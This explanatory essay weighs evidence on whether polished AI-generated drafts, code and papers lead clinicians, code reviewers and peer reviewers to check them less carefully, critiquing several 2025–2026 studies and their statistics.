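Results from real use are also hard to interpret because clinicians can edit a draft without checking it for errors. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, people often rated the drafts as good as clinicians' own replies or better. In hospital trials, however, clinicians seldom used the drafts, and they nearly always edited the ones they did use before sending them. The drafts were generally longer than the replies that clinicians write, so many of the edits may have been cuts, and a doctor can shorten a draft but leave in a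 wrong dose. Clinicians also choose which drafts to use, and probably discard the worst, so the errors in the drafts they send aren't a fair sample of the errors the AI makes.

An experiment could plant errors in AI-drafted replies to patients and count how many the doctors correct. If they missed 40%, that would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show that the AI's writing was to blame. Doctors might miss 40% of the same errors in a nurse's draft, because checking a dose against a patient's record is tedious whoever wrote the reply. A second group of doctors, reviewing colleagues' drafts with the same errors, would show whether the AI's writing made the difference.

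The experiment would also need a third group that writes replies from scratch, because a clinic couldn't decide whether to use the AI from the first two groups alone. Without the AI, most doctors would write the replies themselves and make some errors. If they make 5 errors in 100 replies and the AI makes 10 in 100 drafts, doctors reviewing the drafts have to catch at least half of the AI's errors for patients to be no worse off.

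Clinicians can be effective reviewers. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI tools that write up consultations, cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. If those are shares of notes with at least one such error, the reviewers corrected about 88% of the faulty notes. Speech recognition errors are mostly misheard words, and a strange word in a note is easier to notice than a plausible sentence about something the patient never said. As with Yamada's two translation systems, a newer tool that makes fewer obvious mistakes could lower the share of faulty notes that clinicians correct, even if they check just as carefully.

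According to the same review, omissions may be especially hard to find in AI-written notes, as they were for Virk and Liu's marketing staff. A doctor who reviews a note soon after the appointment can at least compare it with their memory of what the patient said, but the manager who reads the IT proposal wasn't there when its author planned the website.

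## Records of how people check polished work

Participants in an experiment know that a researcher is watching, and many of the experiments so far told people to look for mistakes. Chat logs, code reviews and conference decisions record what thousands of people do when nobody is testing them. These records can show how often people check drafts but not what share of the errors they miss, because nobody plants errors in real work or counts the ones already there. The records also don't include a rough and a polished copy of the same draft, so if managers questioned 30% of rough proposals and 20% of tidy ones, tidiness might have made the managers careless, or the tidy proposals might have been better.

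### Chats that produce a document or an app

Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 for its *AI Fluency Index*. Each had several exchanges, and in 1,209 of them Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's own models, judged whether the user showed each of 11 behaviours. The table covers seven of these behaviours and gives the share of conversations in which each appeared, taken from a chart published with the report.

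| What the user did | With an artifact | Without | Difference in points* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined the work over several messages | 94.1% | 84.5% | +9.7 |
| Clarified the goal | 64% | 49.3% | +14.7 |
| Gave examples of good output | 52.9% | 39.5% | +13.4 |
| Specified a format | 42.8% | 28.3% | +14.5 |
| Pointed out missing context | 15.8% | 21% | −5.2 |
| Questioned the reasoning | 13% | 16.2% | −3.1 |
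| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% | −3.7 |

*Anthropic's figures, which don't always match the rounded shares.

People who asked for an artifact gave more instructions but checked less. Fact-checking was 40% less common, though this is a difference of only about four conversations in every hundred. The samples are large enough that none of the three drops is likely to be due to chance.

Anthropic offers three possible explanations. Users may treat work that looks finished as finished. They may care less about facts in these tasks, since someone designing a web page mostly wants it to look good and work. Or they may check the work outside the chat, where the log doesn't record it. For example, an employee who asks Claude to turn notes into the IT proposal might copy the result into a word processor, notice that it has no adoption plan and write one there.

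The extra instructions might also explain the largest fall. When a user has already given Claude the goal, the format and an example, there may be less missing context to point out.

Users pointed out missing context in only 15.8% of artifact conversations, and short conversations can't explain this low rate. Across the whole sample, users who refined their work pointed out missing context in 22.8% of conversations, compared with 5.7% for those who didn't. Refinement was more common in artifact conversations, so based on these rates, users should have pointed out missing context in about 22% of them. However, refining an artifact may just mean asking for a cosmetic change, such as a blue heading.

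The classifiers may also have missed some checks. A user who writes "the March total is wrong, please fix it" has checked a fact and asked for a revision, and a classifier might record only the revision. Anthropic reports that the rates were stable from day to day and across six languages, but a classifier that always makes the same mistake would also give stable rates. Anthropic does not report how often the classifiers agreed with human readers.

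Anthropic compared finished products with chat answers, which differ in purpose as well as appearance. Polish didn't clearly vary between them, because Claude's ordinary answers are also well spelled and fluent. Anthropic also didn't look for errors in Claude's work, so some users who checked nothing may have had no errors to find.

Press coverage was less careful. The Decoder, a technology news site, claimed in its headline that polished AI output "makes users less likely to check for errors", and its article added that users check less the more polished the output looks. Anthropic's data can't show such a trend because Anthropic didn't measure how polished the outputs looked. The article did list Anthropic's other explanations further down. Anthropic's own wording may have encouraged the causal reading. *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index*, which Anthropic wrote for workplace teams,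 describes users as becoming less likely to evaluate polished outputs and calls this "the artifact effect", before noting that the data are correlational.

### How often people review AI code

Software projects keep better records of review than most offices, because websites such as GitHub store each proposed change, called a pull request, along with its reviews and comments. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) collected these records from 2,135 AI-related projects for *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

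They identified AI use by traces such as a line marking the change as generated by Claude Code. Some tools leave no trace, so the group without traces also contains AI code, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are. They also set aside 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. People reviewed about 20% of the pull requests from these accounts in June 2026.

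Among the rest, people reviewed AI pull requests less often than other pull requests in every month from October 2025 to June 2026. The monthly gap ranged from about 1 percentage point in December to 18 in February, with a median of 8.1. In June, people reviewed 71.2% of the AI pull requests and 78.8% of the others.

The gap nearly disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues calculated a rate for each project and gave more weight to projects with more core contributors. The June rates were 78.1% for AI pull requests and 78.2% for the others. Both results can come from the same records.

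| Project | Core contributors | AI pull requests | Other pull requests | Share reviewed, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| B | 2 | 300 | 100 | 40% |

Neither project treats AI code differently. But if we pool all the pull requests, people reviewed 52.5% of the AI ones and 85% of the others, because most of the AI code is in the project where people review few pull requests of any kind. Weighted by contributors, the rate is about 88% for both kinds. The real gap probably has a similar cause, with a few small, busy teams that produce much of the AI code and review less of their code, whether or not AI wrote it.

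The pooled rate is the right one for estimating how much AI code is unreviewed. The weighted rate is a better guide to whether reviewers treat AI code differently, but it isn't conclusive because fewer projects had AI pull requests than had other pull requests. Comparing AI code with other code within each project would be a more direct test.

Bodkin and colleagues also found that people now write fewer comments per line of code, whether or not the code has AI traces. The table compares June 2026 with March 2024, before the AI tools that leave these traces were in use. It leaves out the 42 high-volume accounts.

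| | March 2024 | June 2026, no AI traces | June 2026, AI traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.90 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed pull request* | 371 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed pull request* | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

*Calculated from the published totals, so approximate.

In June 2026, reviewers wrote about as many comments on an AI pull request as on any other, but the AI ones were about 28% longer. Longer pull requests also account for most of the fall in comments per line since 2024. Differences in length can distort these comparisons, as they can in an experiment where the polished draft is longer. Bodkin and colleagues also counted automatically generated files, so a long pull request may include files that nobody needs to read closely.

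### Longer conversations about AI code

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, seem to have found the opposite. They studied 278,790 review conversations about specific blocks of code in 300 GitHub projects, and report that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than when reviewing human-written code.

The extra discussion is small, about one more comment in every five conversations. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, and an 11.8% increase brings that to about 1.97. The figure for AI code comes from only 6,519 conversations, because AI programs started most of the reviews in the sample, and most of the reviews that people started were of human-written code.

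The count also includes the AI's replies, so longer conversations don't necessarily mean closer checking. In one example, a reviewer asked an AI to move some changes into a separate pull request. The AI offered to do so, then said it couldn't create one. The conversation ran to 16 turns, though two people might have settled the matter in two or three.

Reviewers also seemed less curious about AI code. Requests for clarification made up 17% of their opening comments on AI code, compared with 31% on human-written code. They were also more likely to suggest a change to AI code without asking a question or naming a weakness (32.6% compared with 11.7%). They may have understood the AI's code more easily, or seen little point in asking an AI why it made a choice. A reviewer who asks why an account locks after more than five failed logins may learn that the company wanted it to lock on the fifth,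 so fewer questions could mean fewer bugs found. But Zhong and colleagues didn't know how many bugs the code contained.

Reviewers can skip AI code more often and still discuss it for longer when they do review it. These findings are compatible because Bodkin and colleagues counted all pull requests, including those nobody reviewed, while Zhong and colleagues counted conversations, which unreviewed pull requests don't have. If each reviewed pull request had one conversation, then at the June 2026 review rates, 100 AI pull requests would have 71 conversations averaging 1.97 comments, and 100 others would have 79 averaging 1.76. Both groups would have about 140 comments in total.

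The two studies also define AI code differently. Zhong and colleagues counted only pull requests from an AI program's own account as AI-generated. If a programmer used Claude Code and submitted the result under their own name, Zhong and colleagues would count it as human-written, but Bodkin and colleagues would count it as AI if it had a trace of AI use. Zhong and colleagues' data also end in November 2025, when Bodkin and colleagues' main period had just begun.

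Neither study measured how tidy the code was. Reviewers may have known from the account name or a trace that an AI had written it, and the projects and tasks differed. Even a large gap in review rates would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of polish. In the experiments with seeded bugs, researchers can at least count the errors reviewers miss.

### Complex writing in research papers

Scientific peer review is closer to the IT proposal, because reviewers judge a written argument and can reject it. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before a journal has accepted them. They used the wording of the abstracts to estimate which authors had help from an LLM. For preprints posted since the start of 2023, they checked whether a peer-reviewed journal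 or conference had published the paper by June 2024.

They measured how complex the writing was with the Flesch Reading Ease score, reversed so that a higher number meant harder text. The usual formula for the score is:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

On the Flesch reading ease scale, "Staff can reset own passwords" scores about 83, while "The platform will empower employees to resolve access issues independently" scores about 11, which counts as much more complex. The formula ignores spelling, layout and meaning, so it measures only part of polish.

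Among papers with no sign of LLM help, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published. LLM-assisted papers had more complex writing on average, but among them, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published. Reviewers' scores for all 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. It also appeared when the researchers measured word length or promotional language instead of complexity.

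The LLM-assisted papers with the most complex language did worse with reviewers, which counts against a strong halo effect from impressive prose. Kusumegi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that complex LLM language "often disguises weak scientific contributions". They count papers as weak because reviewers gave them lower scores or didn't accept them, so the language didn't fool reviewers in those cases. A weak paper that did fool its reviewers would count as a good one in this data.

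Reviewers may have marked the paper down because they recognised a chatbot's style, not because they found weaknesses in the science. People have similarly thought less of colleagues who disclosed using AI. Complexity could also indicate how much of the writing the authors left to the LLM, and authors who left most of it may have put less work into the research too.

Kusumegi and colleagues say they can't establish causes. Their method looks only at abstracts and probably misses authors who heavily edited the LLM's text. The data end in June 2024, and prose from the more advanced models released since then may be harder to recognise.

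### Invented references in accepted papers

Some papers contain errors that anyone can verify afterwards. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, published a list of 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The company had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, which gives the number of affected papers as 51. Both counts are about 1% of the papers scanned. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the references cite sources that don't exist, with invented authors, titles or publication details, and that three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

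GPTZero notes that the conference's rules treat such references as grounds for rejection, so these papers were wrongly accepted. The reviewers probably missed the errors, though one could have noticed a strange reference and not thought it worth mentioning. GPTZero benefits from publicity about undetected AI text, but others can check its list by searching for the references.

The list can't give a detection rate because it covers only accepted papers. Suppose each affected paper had 50 references, two of them invented. A reviewer who looked up ten at random would find an invented one about 36% of the time, and three reviewers working independently would catch about 74% of the papers. In that case, about 200 affected papers would have been submitted for 53 to be accepted. If no reviewer looked up any references, only 53 would have been submitted. Records of rejected papers, with the reviewers'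 comments, could help show which number is closer to the truth.

The large study of preprints doesn't fill this gap. Co-author Mathijs de Vaan explained in *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, that his team counted only references it could confirm as real and is studying invented ones separately.

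Fluent prose may have had little to do with these misses. An invented reference looks like a real one whether the paper is well or badly written, and a reviewer usually has to search for the source to find out that it doesn't exist. Rougher writing would help only if it made reviewers suspicious enough to look references up.
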